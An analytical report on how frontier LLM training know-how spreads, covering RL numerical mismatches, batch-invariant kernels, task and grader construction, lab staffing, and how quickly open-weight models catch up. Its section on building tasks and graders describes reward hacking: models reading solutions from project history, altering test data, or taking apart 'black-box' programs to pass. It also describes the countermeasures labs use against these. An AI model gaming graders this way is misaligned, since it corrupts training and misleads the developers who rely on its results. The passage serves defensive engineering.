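The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small errors can compound into a large one. The first column of results below assumes that every token's ratio is 1.001. The second assumes that each token's ratio is off by about 1% in a random direction, so the errors partly cancel out and the typical factor for $n$ tokens is $e^{0.01\sqrt{n}}$.

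| Tokens in the rollout | Always 0.1% too high | About 1% off, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | about $10^{43}$ | 24 |

A correction factor of 22,000 would let one rollout outweigh all the others in its batch. Many methods therefore correct each token separately. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Dang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a good approximation only if both the mismatch and the staleness are small. When training GLM-5 on reasoning tasks, Z.ai ignored tokens whose probabilities under the two programs differed by more than a factor of two.

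A run may fail with little warning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe runs in which the model learned steadily and then training suddenly collapsed, including their own attempts to train Qwen3 models to use tools.

Developers have traced the mismatch to several causes:

- **Number formats.** The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the trainer and the generator have to scale one-byte numbers in the same way. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the training library used a different method by default, so the developers had to modify it.
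- **Choices inside the model.** GLM-5's attention layers select 2,048 earlier tokens to look at. When Z.ai used fast selection programs that did not always make the same choice, the model got drastically worse within a few steps. A slower standard PyTorch function solved the problem. Routers in mixture-of-experts models also make such choices, so Reflection records which experts the generator used and makes the trainer use the same ones.
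- **Conversion to text and back.** The generator might write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the trainer reads it as one. The trainer would then reward a choice that the model never made. Z.ai avoids this by passing on the original tokens.

The PyTorch fix takes hardly any code, and anyone who reads the report can copy it, but someone with only GLM-5's weights would get no hint that it was needed.

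### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that even the generator alone often produces different results from the same input. The main reason is that a serving engine processes requests in batches, and the batch size keeps changing. When a batch is small, a kernel may split one long sum among several processors within the chip to keep them all busy, whereas in a large batch each processor can handle a whole sum. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

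To test this, the lab asked an open Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests there are. In an attention layer, for example, it can cut a sum into pieces of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is then always cut into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. The kernels were also slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test of 1,000 short answers.

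The lab then tried reinforcement learning with the trainer matched exactly to the generator, and training went smoothly. It also went smoothly with ordinary kernels and a correction based on the importance ratio, but without the correction, the reward collapsed partway through. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a small model with exact matching learned in fewer steps and earned a higher reward, but the run was 2.4 times slower. Engineers also had to check every kernel that the two programs used to run the model.

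The replacement kernels that DeepSeek wrote for V4 are batch-invariant too. Of the two that handle attention, one gives each sequence to a single processor, and the other splits a sequence among several when there are too few sequences to use the whole chip. Both add the numbers in the same order, and DeepSeek describes the remaining overhead as negligible.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that batch invariance is not enough to make the trainer and the generator produce identical results if they split the model across different numbers of chips. Developers often have good reason to split it differently. A.X K2's trainer divided the attention layers among eight chips, while its generator kept a full copy of them on each chip because this was faster. Zhang and colleagues wrote kernels that give identical results for both arrangements.

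These ideas spread quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added batch-invariant kernels to the SGLang serving engine in the same month that Thinking Machines Lab published its findings. Few people had understood the problem a few weeks earlier, but a newcomer can now download a solution.

### What raises the ceiling

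Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether small runs can predict large ones in reinforcement learning, as they can to some extent in pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. In most experiments, they trained a model with eight billion weights on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They described the share of correct answers $R$ after compute $C$ with a curve that levels off:

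$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting level, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to get half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 2, a run that uses four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gets 94% of the total gain.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* first tested individual training choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The paper also ran the full recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

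| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Four-byte numbers in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A loss that limits large importance ratios without ignoring those tokens | Much higher ceiling |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger, mixture-of-experts model | Much higher ceiling; beat the small model with a sixth of its training compute |
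| New weights sent in the middle of rollouts | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little effect on the ceiling |

Longer rollouts and larger batches, like method A in the earlier example, do worse than the alternatives in small runs but better in large ones. A newcomer who judged them by a short test would reject them.

The effects in the table can't just be added together. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined the good choices, undoing any one of them usually changed the ceiling very little. They estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 from three identical runs. The four-byte numbers hardly mattered for the small model in the final recipe, but they helped the larger one. Khatri and colleagues advise keeping such precautions because they may prevent trouble in other settings.

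Anyone can use this recipe without repeating the study, which would cost $800,000 even at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for older chips. But the main experiments used problems whose answers are easy to check, and the study did not cover tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns. The forecasts extended to at most about three times the compute used to fit the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found forecasts highly reliable up to twice the compute in maths, but less so in coding and planning. It also argues that most runs end long before performance levels off.

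Reflection saw no sign of a plateau in Beam's run. This is consistent with the 2025 study, whose ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A lab that can keep adding good tasks may be able to raise that ceiling.

### Building tasks and graders

A reinforcement learning task needs an environment, meaning everything the model works with, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. Z.ai built more than 10,000 coding environments from thousands of software projects in nine programming languages.

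Reflection says an AI agent builds its coding tasks from past changes to software projects. For each task, the agent restores the version from before the change, installs everything that version needs, and writes a test program that must fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Other agents then check whether the test rejects good solutions by requiring something the task description never mentioned. To find out whether it accepts bad solutions, an agent tries to pass it with incomplete or incorrect code.

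Any weakness in a grader matters, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. When a model gets the reward without doing the task properly, researchers call it reward hacking. Reflection took precautions against several ways of cheating:

- The project's history could contain the finished solution, so engineers removed the later history.
- The model could change the test data to make a wrong answer pass, so the grader ran in a separate environment.
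- Some tasks asked the model to work with a "black-box" program that it could simply take apart. Reflection expanded its checks to catch this.

For command-line tasks, Reflection gave an agent a list of known tricks and told it to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection then discarded every task the agent managed to cheat on. During training, another model reviewed coding solutions that had passed the tests, and those it judged to be hacks earned no reward.

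Graders also make ordinary mistakes. Reflection started with an open-source program for checking maths answers and found that it rejected some correct answers because of how they were written, such as "sqrt(13)" in plain text, and that it accepted some wrong ones.

A crashed sandbox can also distort training. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task would have succeeded, but four sandboxes crash and the system scores those attempts as zero. Those four then have an advantage of −0.75, and the model learns to avoid whatever it did in them. K2-Horizon's developers filter out such failures before training. Z.ai also removes them and, if more than half of the group is left, fills the gaps with copies of valid attempts.

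Some tasks, such as writing, have no simple test. For these, DeepSeek has the model itself score the answers against written criteria, while also training it to grade better. Some of this grading skill may survive in the released weights, but the criteria and the training examples are separate files.

Environments are also stored separately from the weights, as programs, disk images and hidden tests. As with pretraining data, a company may not have the right to publish all of them. For example, some of Reflection's tasks came from vendors and are proprietary.

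A stolen collection of environments would be useful, but less so as models improved. Z.ai, for example, chose maths and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. A better model would solve many of them every time and learn nothing from those. The method for producing tasks should stay useful longer than the tasks themselves, and a downloaded model can help produce new ones, since agents now do much of the building and checking.

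### How far verl and slime have made this routine

A newcomer no longer has to write the training loop from scratch. Two widely used open frameworks are verl and slime, and Z.ai used slime for GLM-5. Others include NVIDIA's NeMo RL and the smaller framework described in *MOLT* (2026).

The open tools have improved quickly. In May 2025, *INTELLECT-2* (2025) noted that verl ran generation and training in turn in the same process, and presented a framework that separated them. By December, *INTELLECT-3* (2025) described a later version of that framework that updated weights during rollouts, along with a sandbox service and a public hub for environments. Published papers also describe techniques such as masking tokens with extreme importance ratios.

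Teams still have to adapt the software to their own models and tasks. *Motif 3* used NeMo RL but connected it to the team's own training software, because rewriting the model for NeMo RL's standard trainers would have created a second version that might behave differently. In the original slime, a weight update cut off any text the model was writing. *Li²SAO* (2026) changed slime for long coding tasks so that new weights load between the model's actions instead. A competent engineering team could make such changes, and both groups explained theirs publicly.

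The frameworks help less with problems that depend on the workload. In some of Reflection's jobs, the trainer ran out of memory even though every rollout was within the length limit, because the text led the routers to send too many tokens to the same few experts. Sometimes the model was repeating itself, but one failure followed a change in the mix of tasks. An engineer who had read about this would know what to check, but would still need to monitor the routers and find out which tasks caused the problem in their own model.

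Tasks and graders are the least standardized part. Reflection used the open SGLang engine, a public format for tasks, and seven open collections of coding problems. But it reviewed open-source command-line tasks and decided they were not good enough to use. It bought tasks from vendors and made the rest itself, improving its methods each time a training run exposed another fault.

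## How experience is held in teams and moves with people

A lab can improve its training tasks after a failed run only if the people who make the tasks hear what went wrong. In a small company, they may sit in the same room as the people who run the training. In a large one, separate groups collect data, design the model, run the cluster and do the post-training, so most staff know one part of the job well and know the rest only from what colleagues tell them.

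### How a lab divides the work

Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes how these organizations usually divide the work. Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, drew partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, so outsiders can't check much of his account.

According to Lambert, a lab can easily put more people on collecting data, writing tests and adapting models for products, but it seems impossible to do the same for the final decisions about architecture and data. The problem is worse in pretraining, because a lab does only a few big runs a year and every proposed improvement has to fit into one of them. In post-training, teams can add improvements more or less continuously.

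His rule is to enlarge teams only where their work doesn't need co-design, in which two groups shape their parts together. For example, a separate team can look after a model's character. The core modelling team should stay small even as the company grows, and the engineers who build tools for the next model need to keep talking to its researchers.

Problems often arise when a choice made in one kind of work affects another. DeepSeek's cap on activation values kept V4 stable but slowed the Shenzhen team's chips, and the Olmo team's early use of example conversations disrupted its test scores. Each choice was reasonable within one speciality but caused a problem in another, which a person who knew only one of the two would have struggled to predict.

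Lambert argues that a lab can do a lot of good research and still fail to "put it together." Managers may insist on a technical choice that the experiments don't support, or include someone's work in the final model just to avoid conflict. He also thinks it is largely inevitable that the best employees hold much of the know-how, but that labs should try to reduce this.

OpenAI, for example, began planning GPT-4.5 about a year before training started, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes and quotations from OpenAI's 2025 video discussion of the model. Machine-learning and systems staff worked closely together for six to nine months before the run, which helped determine the model's architecture.

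### Hundreds of people for GPT-4.5, five to ten for GPT-4

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and, one speaker said, "almost all of OpenAI's effort." In the same discussion, OpenAI staff estimated that five to ten people could now retrain a model at the level of GPT-4, which the company had released two years earlier.

These numbers are for different models, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much easier the same job became. The estimate was also an informal guess by people who knew the company's systems. But Lambert gives a similar account of Tülu 3, a project he worked on, and he compares the original work with later use of the same approach. The project developed post-training methods for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. It had more than 20 authors, ran from mid-July to late November 2024, and involved evaluating about 1,000 checkpoints. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could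 apply the same approach afterwards. He says pushing the frontier generally takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

Most of the saving in effort comes from skipping the search, because a team repeating a known result already knows that the method works and roughly which settings to use. It also has the tools that the first team had to write, which contain a lot of other people's experience. OpenAI's five to ten people would have the company's code, data and clusters, and ten equally good engineers without them would have a much larger job.

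Existing tools help less when the result is new. In extracts that Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's chief system architect says it couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train across several, and many separate pieces of work had to be ready at about the same time. Early in the run, the projected time to finish was around two years. The estimate fell as engineers fixed one problem after another while the model was training.

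Experience didn't make the team's guesses reliable. When staff bet on the cause of the summation bug, the correct answer got the fewest votes. Experienced people were still useful because they could test one possible cause after another and knew the system well enough to recognise the right one.

### Small teams without frontier experience

Repeating an old result is much easier than producing it first, and some people who have never worked at a frontier lab have done it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group with little money, was made up mostly of talented amateurs. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. An earlier EleutherAI model had also introduced a small change to the transformer, running two parts of each layer side by side instead of one after the other. Google then used this change in PaLM.

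Sceptics conclude from such cases that experience matters less in machine learning than in most software engineering. They add that Anthropic, founded in 2021, needed less than a year to build the infrastructure for training large models from scratch.

The small teams' models, however, were well behind the frontier. PaLM came out two months after EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and had 27 times as many weights. By the $6ND$ estimate, it took more than 40 times as much computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, by then almost two years old, was also far larger than GPT-NeoX-20B. A training run at EleutherAI's scale needs about a hundred chips and seldom has the hardware failures and coordination problems that took up so much of Meta's and ByteDance's effort.

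Anthropic's quick start is evidence that experience moves with people, because several of its founders had already helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI.

The sceptics are partly right, though, because EleutherAI's contribution to PaLM shows that people with no experience of frontier runs can produce good design ideas.

### Three companies that did reach the frontier

Newcomers that caught up with the leaders are a harder test, and the table compares three of them. The dates in the last column are judgements, because there is no agreed point at which a model counts as near the frontier.

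| Company | Staff at the start | Money and chips | Time to a model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founded 2021 | Founders from OpenAI, including leaders of the GPT-3 work | About $700 million raised by April 2022, and billions more by early 2024 | About three years (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) |
| xAI, founded 2023 | Founders from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and elsewhere | About $12 billion raised in 2024; a cluster of 100,000 GPUs | About two years (Grok 3, February 2025) |
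| DeepSeek, founded 2023 | Mostly researchers trained in China | Well over $500 million of hardware, by outside estimates | About a year and a half (R1, January 2025) |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, certainly began with experienced people. One founder was Greg Yang, first author of the work on carrying settings from small models to large ones. DeepSeek is the surprising case, because it appears to have had the least frontier experience and took the least time.

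The common account is that DeepSeek hired young, inexperienced people in China, and publication records support the part about China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the records of people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at a US institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026), covering seven papers, found a similar share, with 53.5% of researchers having spent their whole recorded careers in China.

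The claim that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced looks weaker. Zegart and Johnston describe them as "not so green after all" because the 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1 model.

But citations measure academic success, and a much-cited researcher may never have trained a large model. The records also seem to contain mistakes. They place a few DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at the drug company Otsuka, perhaps because the database confused people who share a name. Such mix-ups would make the American connections look stronger than they were. The study doesn't give the researchers' ages, so it doesn't show whether they were young.

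DeepSeek's staff could also have gained their experience at DeepSeek. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had been building its own GPU clusters for years. DeepSeek's first paper on a language model came out a year before R1, and four people listed as core contributors to an earlier paper were also among R1's 18 core contributors. The update found 31 people on all seven papers, including the one on V4, the same number the original study found on the first five. These should be the same 31 people, unless the two studies counted differently, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Authors can leave before a paper appears, but this suggests that the core team has stayed largely intact.

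DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a company can reach the frontier without hiring many people from the established labs, though hiring them may still help. DeepSeek started two years after Anthropic, when much more had been published, and xAI may have spent some of its first two years building a far larger cluster. The three companies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much time experienced founders saved.

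### Meta's attempt to hire its way back

Meta had experience from Llama 3 and plenty of chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model was "widely panned as a dud" (Fortune, 2026).

That summer Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them enormous pay packages. Fortune reported that Meta spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the lab.

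The lab was nine months old when its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release.

Muse Spark was weaker at carrying out long tasks with tools, and coding took longer to fix. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that version 1.1 still trailed the OpenAI and Anthropic flagships on one coding measure. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index and ranked third, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Its successor, Muse Wonder, scores 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The lower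 score reflects a new version of the index, introduced around the start of November (Raschka, 2026), rather than a decline.

So Meta did get back near the top, and quickly. How much of this came from the new people is harder to say.

The jump from 18 to 52 exaggerates the recovery. Llama 4 Maverick had no reasoning training, which most leading developers had adopted by 2026. Muse Spark had also only just overtaken GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, which came from much smaller companies in China, so a competent lab could probably have made much of the same progress without Meta's recruits.

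Meta also changed several other things at once. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" over 14 months and a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta says the larger version, Muse Wonder Full, handles unfamiliar tasks better because it builds on a larger and stronger pretrained model, so the company's explanation is at least partly about computing power.

But chips alone don't explain the change, since Meta already had a great many when Llama 4 failed. Before the reorganization, Lambert had suggested that Meta was still looking for a way of working that made full use of its talent and resources. The new staff may have brought know-how that Meta lacked, or their arrival may have given managers a reason to break up teams that worked badly together, and the record fits either explanation. The case is decent evidence that money can restore a lost position within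 about a year, at least for a company that already has large clusters and people who know how to run them.

### What companies accuse departing staff of taking

Companies sometimes sue over what former employees take to a rival. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential information to new jobs there.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal secrets, or that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI then asked for six months to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin refused the request, and on 15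 June she dismissed the amended complaint without permission to amend it again.

In June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft of trade secrets. California also generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A lab there can therefore recruit a rival's engineers and benefit from their judgement, as long as the engineers leave the files behind and don't hand over specific secrets.

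The suit is weak evidence of how valuable that judgement is. xAI never proved its allegations, and a company may sue partly to discourage other staff from leaving. A company also has reason to build its case around source code, because a copied file leaves traces that a lawyer can show to a judge, while an engineer's sense of which experiments are worth running does not. Yet in Collins's studies, that kind of knowledge passed mainly through personal contact.

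## How fast others caught up after weights were released

A company can also catch up using what its rivals publish, without hiring their staff. GPT-3 is the best-studied case. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 and sold access to it, but kept the weights private.

### Copying GPT-3 without its weights

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers came to have models similar to GPT-3. He knew of only two teams that had explicitly set out to copy it. EleutherAI fell short with GPT-NeoX-20B, while Meta succeeded with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

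Some experienced labs were much quicker. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months, but didn't announce it until December 2021. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but hadn't realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be until OpenAI published the results.

The main obstacle for developers in general was a lack of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because collecting data was relatively cheap and most of the ideas soon became public.

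| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and errors | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are rough estimates. The 90% range for GPT-3's final run, for example, is $5 million to $33 million. Meta saved money partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. The work had also become easier as other developers published their methods and software.

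Cottier also estimated that, with about $10 million for computing, a team of four would be enough if they had two years of full-time experience between them in training models with at least a billion weights. With only $2 million, the team could afford few mistakes and would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. More money could therefore make up for some missing skill, because a team that can pay for failed runs can learn from them.

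Two years of experience shared among four people is not much, which counts against the idea that only veterans can train a large model. But this is one researcher's estimate from a few cases, for a model that was already two years old. As far as Cottier could tell, no university, very small company or independent group had trained a model like GPT-3 without a larger partner.

Running a model the size of GPT-3 was far easier than training one. Cottier estimated that one excellent computer science graduate could set up BLOOM, an open-weight model of about that size, in three months and run it for about $240 a day.

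### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups now measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. If the open-weight model's score is $s$, its lag on date $t$ is

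$$L(t) = t - \min\{t' : F(t') \ge s\}$$

where $F(t')$ is the best closed model's score on an earlier date $t'$.

| Open-weight model | Date of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Release, July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Release, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Release, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Release, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
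| Amazon Ergo | Release, 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Its lag then grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The average lag over time is therefore higher than the lag at release. If a new open-weight leader came out every 100 days, each 60 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 60 to 160 days before each new release, for an average of 110 days.

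On its own index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The lag is longer in some subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, and at about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The two cybersecurity estimates overlap, and some of the difference between them may come from the choice of models and tests.

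Mozilla used METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. It put the lag at 4.4 months. Since this task length doubled about every 5.5 months for closed models, the best closed model could handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

Mozilla estimated a doubling time of only 3.9 months for open-weight models. If the trends for open-weight and closed models both continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. Open-weight models have trailed for years, so this projection may just reflect uncertainty in the doubling times.

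The research firm SemiAnalysis found longer lags using a different method. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of tests works for the whole history of language models, because developers improve their scores on each test until it no longer separates the leaders. They divided that history into three eras and timed how long an open-weight model took to beat an early closed leader on tests from the same era. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are very few for a trend, and GLM-5.2's six months is well over half the 8.5 months for reasoning models.

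The choice of tests can change which model ranks higher. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but on Raschka's index it only matched a closed model from the spring, before Fable 5 came out. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. On a test of professional work cited by Mozilla, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

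All these measures use release dates, and a lab may have finished a model long before releasing it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They put the delay for Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Amazon released an equally good model 175 days after Fable 5's release, which would be about 289 days after Anthropic finished training it. Amazon may also have held its model back for a while, which would make the gap between the two training dates smaller.

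### Why these lags do not measure the effect of weights

Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1, and Amazon matched Fable 5, by training their own models without having the weights of the models they matched. The 64-day figure therefore describes an experienced lab catching up through its own training. A newcomer who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it the same day, but the 64-day figure can't be used to estimate when that newcomer could train a better model.

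The lag would be a poor measure of how much released weights help, even if every follower used them heavily. Anthropic and OpenAI can also download Kimi K3. If its weights helped all developers equally, they would all move faster and the lag would stay the same.

A better way to judge the effect is to look at developers who had access to strong weights that someone else had trained.

### What developers did with other people's weights

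Developers have had many chances to use released weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases between Meta's first LLaMA model in February 2023 and GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The table shows what six developers did with such models.

| Developer | Available weights | What it did | Pretrained a large model before? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Llama | Followed much of the design, but trained new weights | No | Near the frontier with R1 |
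| Moonshot | DeepSeek-V3 | Followed much of the design, but trained new weights | Yes | Near the frontier with its Kimi models |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 | Post-trained it as Tülu 3 | Yes | A better assistant, below the frontier |
| NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | Adapted it, and also trained its own Nemotron models | Yes | Below the frontier |
| Shenzhen team with Huawei | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Post-trained it on Huawei chips | Huawei had | An adapted model |
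| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Continued the pretraining, then ran reinforcement learning | No full run | Near the frontier in coding |

Only DeepSeek and Moonshot got near the frontier in general ability, and both started training from new random weights. They borrowed design choices, which the original developers had also described in papers. They may also have learned something from running the downloaded models, but the record doesn't show how much.

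Cursor, a US company that makes an AI coding tool, is the best example of what a newcomer to pretraining can do with someone else's weights. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor continued pretraining the model on a data mixture that emphasised code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own product. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, this was Cursor's first continued pretraining run.

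On Cursor's own coding test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A company's own test may favour its own model, but the next version also did well in outside tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which used the same Kimi weights, came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

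Cursor did most of the training itself. In a post quoted in techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), the Cursor developer Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had for the base. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, or nearly six times as much as the base.

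So Cursor could probably have paid for a pretraining run as large as Moonshot's. Starting from Kimi also let it skip collecting the pretraining data, running the early experiments and dealing with the loss spikes. Robinson said Cursor would do full pretraining in the future, but Composer 2.5, released two months later, still used the Kimi base.

Cursor also bought some of its infrastructure from outside. According to Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), Cursor used Kimi through a reinforcement learning service run by the US company Fireworks AI. This fits the prediction that skill gets built into instruments newcomers can buy.

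Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several prominent US developers have, like Cursor, built products on Chinese open-weight models. A company that can't pretrain its own model depends on others to keep releasing better ones, and they may stop or change the terms. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

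Even an experienced lab can have access to a strong model's weights and still release a weak model of its own. Meta could have downloaded DeepSeek-V3's weights more than three months before it released the disappointing Llama 4.

None of the six developers went from adapting someone else's weights to pretraining its first frontier model. This is only limited evidence that they lacked the ability, because some may have been able to but decided it wasn't worth the cost when they could download a good model for free.

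### Papers, chips and people

The companies that caught up quickly had other advantages besides weights, and it is hard to tell them apart.

Published papers clearly help other labs catch up. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that Chinese labs improve faster because they publish details of their models and build on each other's work. But developers usually release the weights and a technical report at about the same time, so it is rarely clear which helped more.

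Sometimes a rival needs very little information. OpenAI kept most of the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret, but several labs had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar case in biology, where a small academic team knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, the team had a program that scored about 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. In both cases, knowing that it could be done gave others a reason to keep trying.

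Computing power explains only part of the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, yet both Chinese companies stayed within months of the frontier. Epoch AI guesses that the ratio of computing spending between rich and poor labs has changed little, and that this is why the lag has changed little too. It doubts that followers can copy enough ideas to make up for a tenfold difference in computing, partly because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

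Experienced staff may also matter, although DeepSeek reached the frontier without hiring many people from the established labs. Researchers move both to and from the established labs, and the richer labs can usually pay them more.

### The dispute over training on rivals' answers

Distillation may help a follower more than copying ideas does, and it doesn't require the stronger model's weights, because a company can pay for a closed model's answers and train its own model on them.

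DeepSeek trained Qwen models of different sizes on R1's answers. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, a maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9%. The training took roughly four billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the amount used in pretraining.

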